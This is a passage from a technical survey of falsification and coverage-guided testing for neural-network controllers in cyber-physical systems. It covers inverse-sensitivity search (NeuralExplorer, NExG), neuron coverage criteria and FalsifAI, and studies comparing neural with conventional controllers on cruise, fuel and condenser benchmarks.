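The 2026 results cover only the signals and simulation budgets that the tools used. The condenser would look safe to an engineer who had only those results, because several methods failed to find a violation in ten attempts each and Part-X estimated the share of failing signals at or near zero. In the free format, even that estimate applies only to the signals that Part-X's team chose to generate, and the magnet's two sets of bounds show how much that choice can matter.

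The share gives equal weight to every point in the input box, but a real steam supply might produce rapid pulses often or never, so the share is also not the probability of failure in service.

Reporting the lowest robustness reached would make a failed search more informative, but the competition's results tables omit it. In the experiments by Yaghoubi and Fainekos, random sampling brought the pressure about two thirds of the way from the middle of the band to a limit, and simulated annealing brought it 80% of the way. The gradient search came within 0.0003 of a violation. A results table would list all three as failures, although only the gradient search showed that the controller had almost no margin.

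An engineer can also measure a search's sensitivity by tightening the requirement until the search finds a violation. Random sampling would typically have found one if each pressure limit had been about 0.085 closer to the middle of the band. It could therefore detect swings of about 0.17 from the middle, but the original requirement fails only at 0.25, which the gradient search showed the condenser can reach.

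The benchmark may have changed since 2018, or newer software may remove such shallow violations. Running one of the original counterexamples through the competition's current checker would show whether the 2026 tools missed a violation that still exists.

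## Small neural-controlled plants: steering trajectories to chosen states

On the condenser, the gradient search calculated how to change the steam flow for one trajectory and one requirement, and it had to repeat the calculation for every new trajectory. An engineer exploring the state space needs a reusable tool that can steer a trajectory to any chosen state at any chosen time. In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala (2020) built such a tool by training a neural network to predict how the starting state must change to move a later state. In *NExG*, Goyal and colleagues (2022) changed the training and proved a bound on how fast the search converges.

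One neural network controls the plant. A second, called the guiding network here, is trained on simulations of the closed loop and steers the search.

### Sensitivity and inverse sensitivity

Write $\xi(x,t)$ for the state that the closed loop reaches at time $t$ after starting from $x$. Sensitivity is the change in that state when the starting state changes by $v$:

$$\Phi(x_0, v, t) = \xi(x_0+v,\,t) - \xi(x_0,\,t).$$

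Inverse sensitivity is the change in the starting state that moves the state at time $t$ by $v$. With $\xi^{-1}(y,t)$ for the starting state from which the system reaches $y$ at time $t$,

$$\Phi^{-1}(y, v, t) = \xi^{-1}(y+v,\,t) - \xi^{-1}(y,\,t).$$

Below 22 °C, the heated cabinet with the one-neuron controller follows $\dot T = 12 - 0.6\,T$, so the gap between two temperatures shrinks to 30% of its size in two minutes. To make the cabinet 0.5 °C warmer after two minutes, the engineer has to start it 1.66 °C warmer. Above 22 °C, the gap shrinks only to 82% in the same time, so starting the cabinet 0.61 °C warmer is enough. Inverse sensitivity therefore depends on where the trajectory runs as well as on the size of the change.

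For a linear system $\dot x = Ax$, the inverse sensitivity is exactly $e^{-At}v$. Most nonlinear systems have no such formula. Goyal and Duggirala point out that a truncated series can approximate the inverse sensitivity for smooth dynamics, but that the series is hard to compute when the system switches modes or the controller is not smooth. They therefore learn the inverse sensitivity from data.

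### Learning from pairs of simulations

Simulators normally run forwards in time, but a pair of forward runs also contains values of the inverse sensitivity. If trajectories from $x_0$ and $x_0'$ are at $x_t$ and $x_t'$ at time $t$, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(x_t,\ x_t'-x_t,\ t) = x_0'-x_0.$$

Each pair gives one training example for every recorded time step. The method needs neither the plant's equations nor the controller's weights.

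NeuralExplorer typically starts from 30 or 50 trajectories and pairs each with every other, so 40 trajectories would give 780 pairs, many of them of trajectories that are far apart. NExG starts from 40 random states, runs ten more simulations from the immediate neighbourhood of each, and trains only on the resulting 400 close pairs. Goyal and colleagues place the extra starting states within 0.01 of the original, while *Behavioral Validation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, 2022) gives 0.001 for an otherwise identical experiment.

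NExG's training took 8 to 14 minutes per system, up to 60% less than NeuralExplorer's. It was faster because NExG has fewer pairs to train on, which it achieves by running more simulations, 440 where NeuralExplorer would run 40. For a plant that takes a minute to simulate, the extra 400 runs would take far more time than the shorter training saves.

The close pairs are meant to fix a weakness in the last part of the search. As a trajectory approaches its target, the correction still needed becomes very small. On four test systems, Goyal and colleagues found that NeuralExplorer's prediction error levelled off above zero as the requested correction shrank. Near the target, the error can therefore be larger than the correction. NExG's guiding network learns only the direction of the change in starting state, which avoids the numerical problems of learning very small vectors.

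### The ReachDestination algorithm

NExG's search algorithm, ReachDestination, takes a target state $z$, a time $t$, a tolerance $\delta$, a scaling factor $s$ between 0 and 1, and an integer correction period $p$.

1. Simulate from some allowed starting state, and find the difference $w$ between the target and the state at time $t$.
2. Use the guiding network to predict the change in starting state that would move the state at time $t$ by $s\,w$. Apply the change, and if the result lies outside the allowed starting set, replace it with the nearest allowed state.
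3. Assume that the state at time $t$ has moved by exactly $s\,w$, and repeat step 2 from there until there have been $p$ predictions.
4. Simulate from the new starting state to find out where the trajectory really goes, and compute a new $w$. This is a course correction.
5. Stop if the trajectory is within $\delta$ of the target at time $t$, or if the simulation budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

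A small $s$ keeps each prediction local, where the guiding network is most accurate. A large $p$ saves simulations, but errors can build up between corrections. In one example, correcting after every four predictions instead of after each one cut the number of simulations from 23 to 7.

The engineer can also change the route, for example by having the search move one state variable at a time or stop early to produce a near miss.

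In the mountain car benchmark, Goyal and Duggirala looked for the farthest point that a car can reach on the left-hand hill and still get to the top of the right-hand one, rather than checking a pass-or-fail requirement. They used NeuralExplorer's version of the search, which has no $s$ or $p$ and corrects after every prediction. The answer was about 1.17 when the car started in the original interval. After doubling the interval's width, they used the same guiding network to find trajectories that reached 1.30.

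### How fast the search converges

With the exact inverse sensitivity, each course correction would multiply the distance to the target by $1-sp$. Starting from a distance $d_0$, the search would then need

$$k^* = \left\lceil \frac{\log(d_0/\delta)}{-\log(1-sp)} \right\rceil$$

simulations after the initial one. System 1 in the evaluation has two state variables and a controller with six hidden layers. With $d_0 = 0.43$, $\delta = 0.004$, $s = 0.1$ and $p = 1$, the formula gives $4.68/0.105 = 44.4$, or 45 simulations after rounding up. NExG needed 52. The same formula gives these predictions for the other settings that Goyal and colleagues tested on this system:

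| $s$ | $p$ | $sp$ | Simulations predicted | Simulations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 466 | 528 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 92 | 105 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 45 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 45 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only the product $sp$ seems to matter. The search needs 52 simulations whether it makes ten small predictions per simulation ($s=0.01$, $p=10$) or one larger prediction ($s=0.1$, $p=1$).

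The convergence theorem extends this to an imperfect guiding network, under four assumptions:

- Between time 0 and time $t$, the distance between any two trajectories changes by a factor of at least $\eta_1$ and at most $\eta_2$, with $\eta_1$ above zero and $\eta_2$ finite.
- For requested changes up to some radius $r$, the network's error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\|\Phi^{-1}\| + \varepsilon_{\text{abs}}$, which combines a proportional part and a fixed part.
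- The errors are small enough that $\gamma = 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\,\eta_2/\eta_1$ is positive and $r_\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{abs}}\,\eta_2/\gamma$ is at most $r$.
- The search may start from any state, and $s$ lies between $r_\varepsilon/d_0$ and the smaller of $r/d_0$ and $1/p$.

After $k$ course corrections, the distance to the target is then at most

$$(1-sp\gamma)^k\, d_0 + \frac{r_\varepsilon}{s}.$$

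The proportional error slows the search, and the fixed error limits how close to the target the bound can guarantee the search will get. The last term is divided by $s$, so very small steps weaken the guarantee. If $r_\varepsilon = 0.0002$, the limit is 0.002 for $s=0.1$, which is within the tolerance of 0.004, but rises to 0.02 for $s=0.01$, which exceeds the tolerance.

If the fixed error was negligible on system 1, the first four rows of the table imply that each correction closed about 87% of the intended distance. On system 11, however, the search started 0.37 from the target and needed only 37 simulations. The formula predicts 43 for the exact inverse sensitivity with $s=0.1$ and $p=1$, so the search's steps must have been longer than intended.

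A likely reason is that the network supplies only a direction. The algorithm sets the length of each step in proportion to the remaining distance, without allowing for how much the plant shrinks or stretches a change over time. In the cabinet below 22 °C, where a change shrinks to 30% in two minutes, such steps would be too short. With $sp=1$, the search would need about 14 simulations to narrow a gap from 0.5 °C to 0.004 °C, whereas a step of the right length would need only one. In a plant that triples a change, the same steps would be three times the right length. Each correction would overshoot by twice the remaining distance, and the search would move away from its target. Reducing $sp$ to 0.1 would make it converge.

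Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are hard to obtain in practice, and give no values for their test systems. If neighbouring trajectories can approach or separate at a relative rate of up to 1 per second, a standard but pessimistic estimate is that $\eta_2/\eta_1$ can be as high as $e^4 \approx 55$ after two seconds, so the proportional error would have to stay below 1.8%. The guiding networks' mean errors ranged from 4.2% to 17%. The theorem helps explain why the search converges, but an engineer cannot yet use it to guarantee that a search on one of these systems will succeed.

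### NExG against NeuralExplorer

The evaluation covers 20 systems with two to six state variables, including pendulums, a unicycle and a car with adaptive cruise control. Their controllers have one to ten hidden layers. Each tool ran 250 times per system, with a limit of 30 simulations per run. The targets were random states that the system could reach at the chosen time.

On average, NeuralExplorer's trajectories ended at 4.3% to 22.5% of their initial distance from the target, and NExG's at 0.3% to 3.9%. NExG also used fewer simulations, averaging 4 to 17 compared with NeuralExplorer's 10 to 30. On nine of the systems, NeuralExplorer averaged 30 simulations, the limit, so practically none of its runs came within the tolerance. This fits the explanation that its prediction errors dominate near the target.

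NExG used $s=0.5$ and $p=2$, so $sp=1$, and an exact inverse sensitivity would have reached every target in one correction. The additional simulations were needed because the inverse sensitivity was approximate. NExG needed only 6 to 8 simulations on three of the four cruise control systems, which have six state variables each, so the number of simulations did not simply rise with the number of variables. It needed 17 on the fourth, whose controller has ten hidden layers. The guiding network's mean error was also higher on that system, at 12% compared with 7% to 8% on the other three.

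### NExG against S-TaLiRo

To search for a violation, NExG aims to reach a random state in the unsafe set at the time when its first trajectory comes closest to that state. It then runs ReachDestination until a trajectory enters the unsafe set. Goyal and colleagues compared this with S-TaLiRo's robustness-guided random walk, again with 250 runs per system. They allowed NExG 50 simulations per run, and S-TaLiRo 100 on the systems with two to four variables and 150 on those with six. The table gives selected results.

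| System | Variables | S-TaLiRo: mean simulations | S-TaLiRo: mean robustness | NExG: mean simulations | NExG: mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | −0.02 | 4 | −0.014 |
| 9 | 4 | 76 | 0.005 | 22 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 4 | 88 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.005 |
| 12 | 4 | 98 | 0.058 | 6 | −0.009 |
| 18 | 6 | 150 | 0.81 | 14 | −0.002 |
| 20 | 6 | 145 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.015 |

On system 12, S-TaLiRo typically used almost its whole budget without finding a violation, while NExG typically found one after six simulations. S-TaLiRo's mean of 98 simulations, with a limit of 100, implies that a few of its runs did find a violation and stop early. NExG's mean robustness was positive on systems 8, 9 and 20, so some of its runs there must have failed to find one.

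The requirements favour NExG because it can aim at a particular state, and each requirement forbids the system from entering a small box of states during a short interval. On system 12, the box measures 0.05 along each of its four axes, and the allowed starting states fill a box ten times as wide. NExG handles only a restricted class of requirements, which excludes ones like the magnet's settling requirement.

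The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline, S-TaLiRo, which ran with its default setting for adapting the random walk. The gradient search that Yaghoubi and Fainekos used on the condenser would have been a closer match to NExG, because it also calculates how changes pass through the closed loop, but it needs no training. The study does not include that search. It also does not compare running times, because S-TaLiRo runs in MATLAB and NExG in Python.

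Goyal and Duggirala reported times for one benchmark, on which NeuralExplorer found a violation in 2.5 seconds, while S-TaLiRo took 11 or 121 seconds depending on how it computed distances. The 2.5 seconds do not include training, which took between 10 and 115 minutes on their systems. They found that S-TaLiRo was faster on some other examples, one of which Goyal identifies as a model of buckling.

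### Counting the training simulations

NExG's averages leave out the 440 simulations it needs for training. With these included, a single search on system 12 takes about 446 simulations, compared with 98 for S-TaLiRo.

Goyal and colleagues reply that the guiding network learns a general property of the closed loop from starting states across the whole domain, so engineers can reuse the network for other requirements. They add that they wanted to show the value of learning in advance, not to compete with S-TaLiRo, and that standard gradient methods discard information from earlier simulations.

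The number of searches needed to offset the simulations used in training depends on the system. On system 12, NExG saves 92 simulations per search, so five searches are enough. On system 3, it saves only four per search and would need 110 searches.

Counting simulations also leaves out how often each tool succeeds. If every S-TaLiRo simulation on system 12 had the same chance of finding a violation, a mean of 98 would imply a chance of about 1 in 2,500, and a run of 446 simulations would succeed about one time in six. On system 10, the same calculation gives S-TaLiRo about a two-thirds chance of success with NExG's full budget. Both figures may be too low, because a guided search should improve as it goes on. Still, training seems worthwhile on system 12 even for one requirement, a closer call on system 10, and a waste on system 3. Running S-TaLiRo with the larger budget would settle the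 question.

The reply also leaves out a limit on reuse, which is that the guiding network describes only one closed loop with one controller. If the engineer finds a violation and retrains the controller, the inverse sensitivity changes, and the guiding network may need another 440 simulations. Training the guiding network is therefore most worthwhile when the requirements change often but the controller stays the same.

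The two kinds of tool can also work together. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 100 simulations. The researchers then passed its best trajectory to NExG by hand as a starting point, and NExG's fourth trajectory was a counterexample.

### Coverage by reached targets

ReachDestination can aim at any state, so another way to measure coverage is to choose targets at random and count how many the search can reach. Goyal and colleagues tried this on system 1 at one fixed time. They used the search to push the final state as far as possible in each direction along each axis, and drew a box through the extreme points. They then sampled 200 targets uniformly from the box. NExG came within 0.004 of 137 of them, or 68.5%.

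A successful search can score below 100% because the box also contains states that the system cannot reach. Suppose the starting set is a unit square and the plant moves each point $(x,y)$ to $(x+y,\,y)$. The reachable set is a slanted parallelogram with an area of 1, but the smallest upright box around it has an area of 2. A search that could reach every reachable state would therefore score only 50%.

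The failed attempts on system 1 fit this explanation. Most ended with a starting state on the edge of the allowed set, which suggests that the trajectory to the target would have to begin outside it. When the researchers drew a tighter shape, with sides in other directions, coverage was much better.

The score could also be too high. The search itself sets the sides of the box, so if it stops short of a true extreme, the test never samples the states beyond it. The 68.5% estimates the chance that the search can reach another randomly chosen target, not the share of the box that trajectories have visited. With 200 samples, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere between 62% and 75%.

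Goyal describes a variant that avoids unreachable targets. The engineer divides the starting set into parts, runs simulations from a few states in each, and uses the final states of those simulations as targets. Every target is then reachable, so any miss is a failure of the search. However, this limits the targets to states that ordinary sampling already reaches.

When the search misses a target in the box, backward reachability analysis can help explain why. This method, the subject of *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), works back from a target set to the states that lead to it. If a set known to contain all such states does not overlap the allowed starting set, the target is unreachable, and the miss does not indicate a fault in the search.

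### Mode switches and chaotic dynamics

Inverse sensitivity makes sense only if each final state comes from exactly one starting state, and the convergence theorem also requires neighbouring trajectories to stay reasonably close. Mode switches can break both conditions. The cart on the shelf from the discussion of coverage stays still if it starts before the edge at 0.95, and rolls away at speed 1 otherwise. After one second it cannot be between 0.95 and 1.95, so a search for a target in that gap can only jump back and forth across the edge. If the rolling cart later hits a buffer and stops, many starting positions lead to the same final position.

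NeuralExplorer's tests included two hybrid oscillators and a quadrotor with five modes and a neural controller. The table shows how much of the initial distance remained after one and after five simulations. Each range covers the averages for ten targets.

| System | After one simulation | After five simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid oscillator | 13–29% | 1–10% |
| Smooth hybrid oscillator | 13–23% | 2–18% |
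| Quadrotor | 10–67% | 2–13% |
| Rössler system (chaotic) | 20–34% | 6–14% |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 29–58% | 5–17% |

The search made progress on every system but did not always get close to the chosen state. On the hybrid oscillator, the remaining distance was between 0.03 and 0.31, and the tolerance was 0.01 or less. The averages don't show whether the misses were concentrated near mode switches.

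These results may not carry over to NExG. Goyal and colleagues expect it to work on hybrid systems, but they report no tests on them. NExG's training pairs start so close together that few will straddle a switching boundary. For the cart, with starting positions between 0 and 1, there is about a 45% chance that none of 40 random positions lies within 0.01 of the edge. The guiding network would then have no example of the jump. NeuralExplorer's widely separated pairs cross the edge often, although a network trained on them will tend to smooth out the jump.

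The creases of a ReLU controller cause less trouble. Crossing one changes the inverse sensitivity, as it does for the cabinet at 22 °C, but the next simulation shows the error and the search can correct it.

Chaotic systems become harder to steer as trajectories get longer. With its usual parameters, the Lorenz system multiplies a small error in the starting state by about 90 in five seconds, the length of NeuralExplorer's runs on that system. A few corrections can still compensate for an error of that size. After 20 seconds the factor is in the tens of millions, and no guiding network is likely to be accurate enough. Goyal and colleagues warn that convergence can fail badly on chaotic systems.

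### Inputs that vary over time

In all these experiments, the starting state alone determines the trajectory. Neither tool can search for a changing reference signal on the magnet or a pulsing steam flow on the condenser, so the results don't show how the tools would perform on those benchmarks.

An engineer could describe the input by control points and treat each as an extra state variable that stays constant during the run. This would add three variables for the magnet's fixed format and 20 for the condenser's. But many combinations of starting state and input can lead to the same physical state, so the inverse sensitivity would no longer have a single value, and the search would need a rule for choosing one of these combinations. Goyal and Duggirala named environmental inputs as future work in 2020, and Goyal and colleagues did so again in 2022.

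The tool that Kötz and colleagues tested on the magnet in 2026 instead learns a model of the system's dynamics from data and uses optimal control to find an input signal that makes the system violate the requirement. The inputs can vary, but the search is again tied to a particular requirement.

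## Cruise and fuel control: coverage inside the network

Apart from the gradient search on the condenser, the methods described so far treat the neural controller as a black box and choose the next test based on earlier inputs, visited states or robustness scores. An engineer can also record the activity of the controller's neurons during each simulation and favour tests that produce new patterns of activity. Researchers have tried this on two car systems, adaptive cruise control and fuel control.

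### The two control tasks

An adaptive cruise control holds the speed that the driver has chosen, but slows down when the car in front gets too close. The search varies the acceleration of the lead car, and the controller sets the acceleration of its own car. In the version that MathWorks distributes, the safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. With $d$ for the gap in metres and $v$ for the car's own speed in metres per second, the requirement is

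$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(d \ge 10 + 1.4\,v).$$

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m. The safe distance at that speed is 10 + 1.4 × 20 = 38 m, which leaves a margin of 2 m. The lead car then starts to brake at 2 m/s². If the controller starts braking equally hard one second later, the gap has shrunk to 39 m and the margin to 1 m. The margin then grows again, because the safe distance shrinks faster than the gap as the following car slows. If the controller starts braking after two seconds instead, the gap is already down to 36 m, which is 2 m less than the safe distance.

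The definition of a safe distance strongly affects which tests fail. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed limit of 10 m in its cruise control example. Under that rule, the two-second delay still leaves a margin of 26 m when braking begins.

The fuel control system keeps the ratio of air to fuel in an engine near a reference value while the driver moves the pedal. Its requirements limit $\mu$, the relative error between the actual ratio and the reference. One requires the size of $\mu$ to stay below 0.008 from 11 to 50 seconds. If the reference is 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel, the ratio must stay between about 14.58 and 14.82. Another applies only after the pedal angle goes from below 8.8 to above 40, or the reverse, within 0.05 seconds. The error must then be below 0.008 from one to five seconds after the movement.

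Both systems come with conventional controllers. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to replace them using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in simulation and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. For cruise control, the reward increases as the car approaches the chosen speed and decreases when the car gets closer than the safe distance. A network can therefore earn a high total reward even if it occasionally lets the car get too close to the lead car, so a separate search for violations is needed.

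### Counting active neurons

Programmers often measure how many lines of a program their tests have run. This is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same lines of code and the differences lie in the numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $h$ in at least one test, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are covered:

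$$\frac{\text{number of neurons with output above } h \text{ in some test}}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same input covers 67% of them with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), however, cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost all neurons.

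With a fixed threshold, neuron coverage never falls when an engineer adds tests. Measures that use the exact outputs can fall, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows this for one based on variance. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the tests now cover more cases. The measure's inventors proposed updating the score only when it rises, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42%. A search that keeps or discards tests according to their coverage would have the same problem.

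### Adding time

An image classifier runs once per test, but a controller runs at every time step. One that acts every 0.1 seconds runs 500 times in a 50-second simulation. Plain neuron coverage pools these runs and ignores their order, so a neuron active for 0.1 seconds counts the same as one active for 40 seconds. The score can also reach its maximum after very few simulations, after which it is no use for choosing between tests.

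In 2022, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, in *FalsifAI*, proposed eight coverage criteria that take time into account. They fall into three families:

- **Instant.** A neuron is covered if its output exceeds the threshold at some moment. In the top-$k$ version, it must be among the $k$ highest outputs in its layer at some moment.
- **Interval.** The neuron must stay above the threshold, or among the top $k$, for a given duration.
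- **Differential.** The neuron's output must rise by more than a given amount within a given interval. A second criterion requires a fall instead, and two more concern steady rises and steady falls.

The following table shows how these differ for a layer of four neurons during one short simulation.

| Neuron | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
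| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, instant coverage is 50%, because A and B exceed the threshold at some moment. If a neuron has to stay above 0.5 for two seconds, only B qualifies and coverage is 25%. If its output has to rise by more than 0.5 within one second, only A qualifies. C never reaches the threshold, but it is the only neuron that rises steadily for four seconds. For $k=1$, A and B each have the highest output at some moment, but only B stays highest for two seconds. D satisfies none of the criteria.

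Suppose the lead car brakes for longer in a second simulation, and A stays at 0.9 for three seconds. Instant coverage remains at 50%, so by that measure the second test adds nothing. Interval coverage rises from 25% to 50%. A search that uses interval coverage would keep the second test because the controller responded in a new way.

The extra detail requires the engineer to choose a threshold, a duration and an interval, and different choices will favour different tests.

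### FalsifAI's two loops

FalsifAI uses coverage to decide where to search and robustness to search there. Lyu (2023), in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes an outer loop for exploration and an inner loop for exploitation. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, adds details of the queue that connects them. Together they work as follows:

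1. Generate input signals, simulate them and record the outputs of the controller's neurons.
2. Put the signals that increase coverage into a queue.
3. Take a signal from the queue and start a local search there. The local search tries similar signals and moves towards lower robustness.
4. If the robustness becomes negative, stop and return the signal as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, add any new signals that increased coverage to the queue and continue.

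For example, suppose one cruise control test leaves a margin of 3 m and activates no new neurons, while another leaves a margin of 12 m but activates two. A search guided only by robustness would continue from the first, but FalsifAI would queue the second because a different response from the controller may lead to a different kind of failure. The inner loop then searches nearby for a test whose margin is below zero.

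Adimoolam and colleagues similarly combined coverage with a local search, but measured coverage over the input signals. Measuring coverage inside the network should avoid wasting simulations on different signals that produce nearly the same response. It can also separate similar signals that produce different responses, whereas a coarse grid over the inputs would put those signals in the same cell.

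An early version of the work, *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems* by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, tested four criteria on cruise control and found that they increased the share of successful searches. The full evaluation used three systems (cruise control, fuel control and a DC-to-DC power converter), six requirements and 18 trained networks. FalsifAI found violations significantly more often than Breach and S-TaLiRo.

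A more informative comparison is with a third method, which also alternates between exploration and local search but explores by covering the input space. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neuron criteria generally give better guidance, but that FalsifAI is not always better than this method. Lyu describes FalsifAI's success rate as close to or better than the input-space method's on six cruise control networks, with 30 attempts on each. Much of the improvement over Breach and S-TaLiRo may therefore come from exploring at all, and less of it from measuring coverage inside the network. An engineer would also have to choose among eight criteria without knowing which will work best on a new controller.

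### Neuron coverage as a guide to faults

Other researchers had raised doubts about neuron coverage before FalsifAI appeared. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper from 2019, argued that earlier tools had found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. High coverage was a by-product of that search and probably not the reason it succeeded.

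Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link directly. They took two standard algorithms for generating adversarial images and added a term that rewards activity spread across more neurons. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites with different levels of coverage, containing more than 200,000 images in total. The eight networks recognised digits, classified photographs or predicted steering angles from road images. The researchers calculated how coverage correlated with three properties of a test suite, obtaining 64 results for each property.

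| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the network's predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Higher coverage therefore tended to make the test suites worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, because a search can raise coverage while worsening the properties that testers want. They do not conclude that neuron coverage is useless.

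FalsifAI differs from this experiment in three ways. First, it varies input signals within their allowed range rather than changing pixels, so it cannot raise coverage by producing an unnatural image. A lead car that switches between full acceleration and full braking every second may still be unrealistic, but the input format permits it with or without coverage guidance. Second, FalsifAI judges failures by the robustness of the whole trajectory, so activating more neurons never counts as success in itself. Third, it uses coverage only to select starting points for the local search. Coverage therefore does not need to correlate with failure, as long as the starting points are varied enough for the search to reach different minima.

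It is less certain that neuron coverage provides that variety. The experiments in *DeepXplore* suggest that it makes generated inputs more diverse, but Kim and colleagues argue that coverage and diversity are different. For networks that choose actions, *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study that found no relation between high neuron coverage and high reward in the mountain car, the benchmark on which Goyal and Duggirala tested NeuralExplorer. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes another study in which tests that covered more of the state space tended to produce lower rewards. Low reward is not the same as a violation, but these two studies suggest that state coverage may be a better guide to unsafe behaviour than neuron coverage. FalsifAI's comparison does not include a version that explores by state coverage.

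The older evidence does apply if an engineer uses neuron coverage to decide when to stop testing. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports unusual behaviour that appeared only after coverage had reached 100%. A controller with 30 neurons could reach full instant coverage in its first simulation, which runs the network hundreds of times, while almost all possible movements of the lead car remain untested. The interval and differential criteria take longer to satisfy, so they can guide a search for longer, but satisfying them fully does not rule out a violation either.

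Recordings of a network's internal activity may be more useful once a search has found failures. Lyu and colleagues compare failing and passing simulations to find the weights that are probably responsible. In cruise control, nobody can label a single acceleration command as wrong, because its effect depends on the commands before and after it. Their method therefore estimates how much each weight influenced the sequence of commands leading up to a violation, and gives a high rank to weights that mattered more in failing runs than in passing ones. They made 6,067 faulty controllers by altering the weights of controllers from 13 working systems, and the method located most of the faults. These faults were artificial, and faults that arise in training may be spread over many weights.

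### Neural and conventional controllers

Song and colleagues compared neural and conventional controllers on nine systems from seven industrial domains, including cruise control, fuel control and the steam condenser. The neural controllers did not always perform better. Some had difficulty setting several outputs at once or balancing several requirements. The researchers also found that existing falsification tools were not effective enough on the neural versions. They then built combined controllers that switch between a neural and a conventional one. In most cases, the best of these switched according to the driving or operating scenario. Combined controllers add new mode switches to the system, and a search for unsafe behaviour has to cover these too.

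More recently, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) compared conventional and neural controllers in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They ran S-TaLiRo with simulated annealing on eight requirements for fuel control, a wind turbine and the steam condenser. For each requirement and controller, they made 30 attempts of up to 300 simulations. On average, S-TaLiRo found a violation in 26.25 of the 30 attempts with conventional controllers and in 18.25 with neural ones.

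The totals behind these averages suggest that S-TaLiRo did worse with neural controllers mainly because it broke fewer requirements, rather than because it succeeded less reliably on those it could break. Over eight requirements, the averages amount to 210 successful attempts with conventional controllers and 146 with neural ones. Yusuf and Gaaloul write that S-TaLiRo broke seven requirements with conventional controllers and five with neural ones, although their table gives eight and six. If the counts in the text are correct, S-TaLiRo succeeded in all 30 attempts on each of the seven requirements. With neural controllers, it succeeded in 26 attempts on the condenser and in all 30 on each of the other four requirements.

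On this reading, S-TaLiRo nearly always succeeded or always failed. Most of the difference comes from at least two requirements: it found a violation of them on every attempt with a conventional controller and on no attempt with a neural one. The count of successful attempts doesn't show whether the neural controllers meet these requirements or have violations that S-TaLiRo cannot find.

The condenser results have the same ambiguity. Yusuf and Gaaloul trained four neural controllers with different reinforcement learning algorithms.

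| Condenser controller | Successful attempts out of 30 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 30 | 0.2 s |
| Neural, A2C | 29 | 70.2 s |
| Neural, DDPG | 26 | 59.4 s |
| Neural, TD3 | 25 | 80.4 s |
| Neural, PPO | 24 | 85.6 s |

In the experiments by Yaghoubi and Fainekos, one condenser simulation took about 0.1 seconds. At a similar speed, the 0.2 seconds needed to falsify the conventional controller allows only about two simulations, so a large share of inputs probably violates the requirement with that controller. The neural controllers may take longer to falsify because they control the pressure better. Running the network at every step may also account for part of the extra time, which can't be ruled out because the study does not report the number of simulations separately.

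Yusuf and Gaaloul attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the neural models. Across eight systems, the neural versions average 141.5 relevant Simulink blocks, compared with 116.5 for the conventional ones. The number of blocks is an indirect explanation at best, because it does not determine how many inputs cause a violation. The neural lane-keeping system has fewer relevant blocks than its conventional counterpart (86 compared with 219), but the falsification experiments did not include the neural version.

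Measuring how often random inputs violate each requirement would help to separate the explanations. If random inputs also cause fewer violations with the neural controller, it is probably safer over the tested range. If another method finds violations that S-TaLiRo misses, S-TaLiRo's search is at fault. This does happen with some neural controllers, since FalsifAI found violations in them more often than the standard tools did.

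### Replacing the network with a simple program

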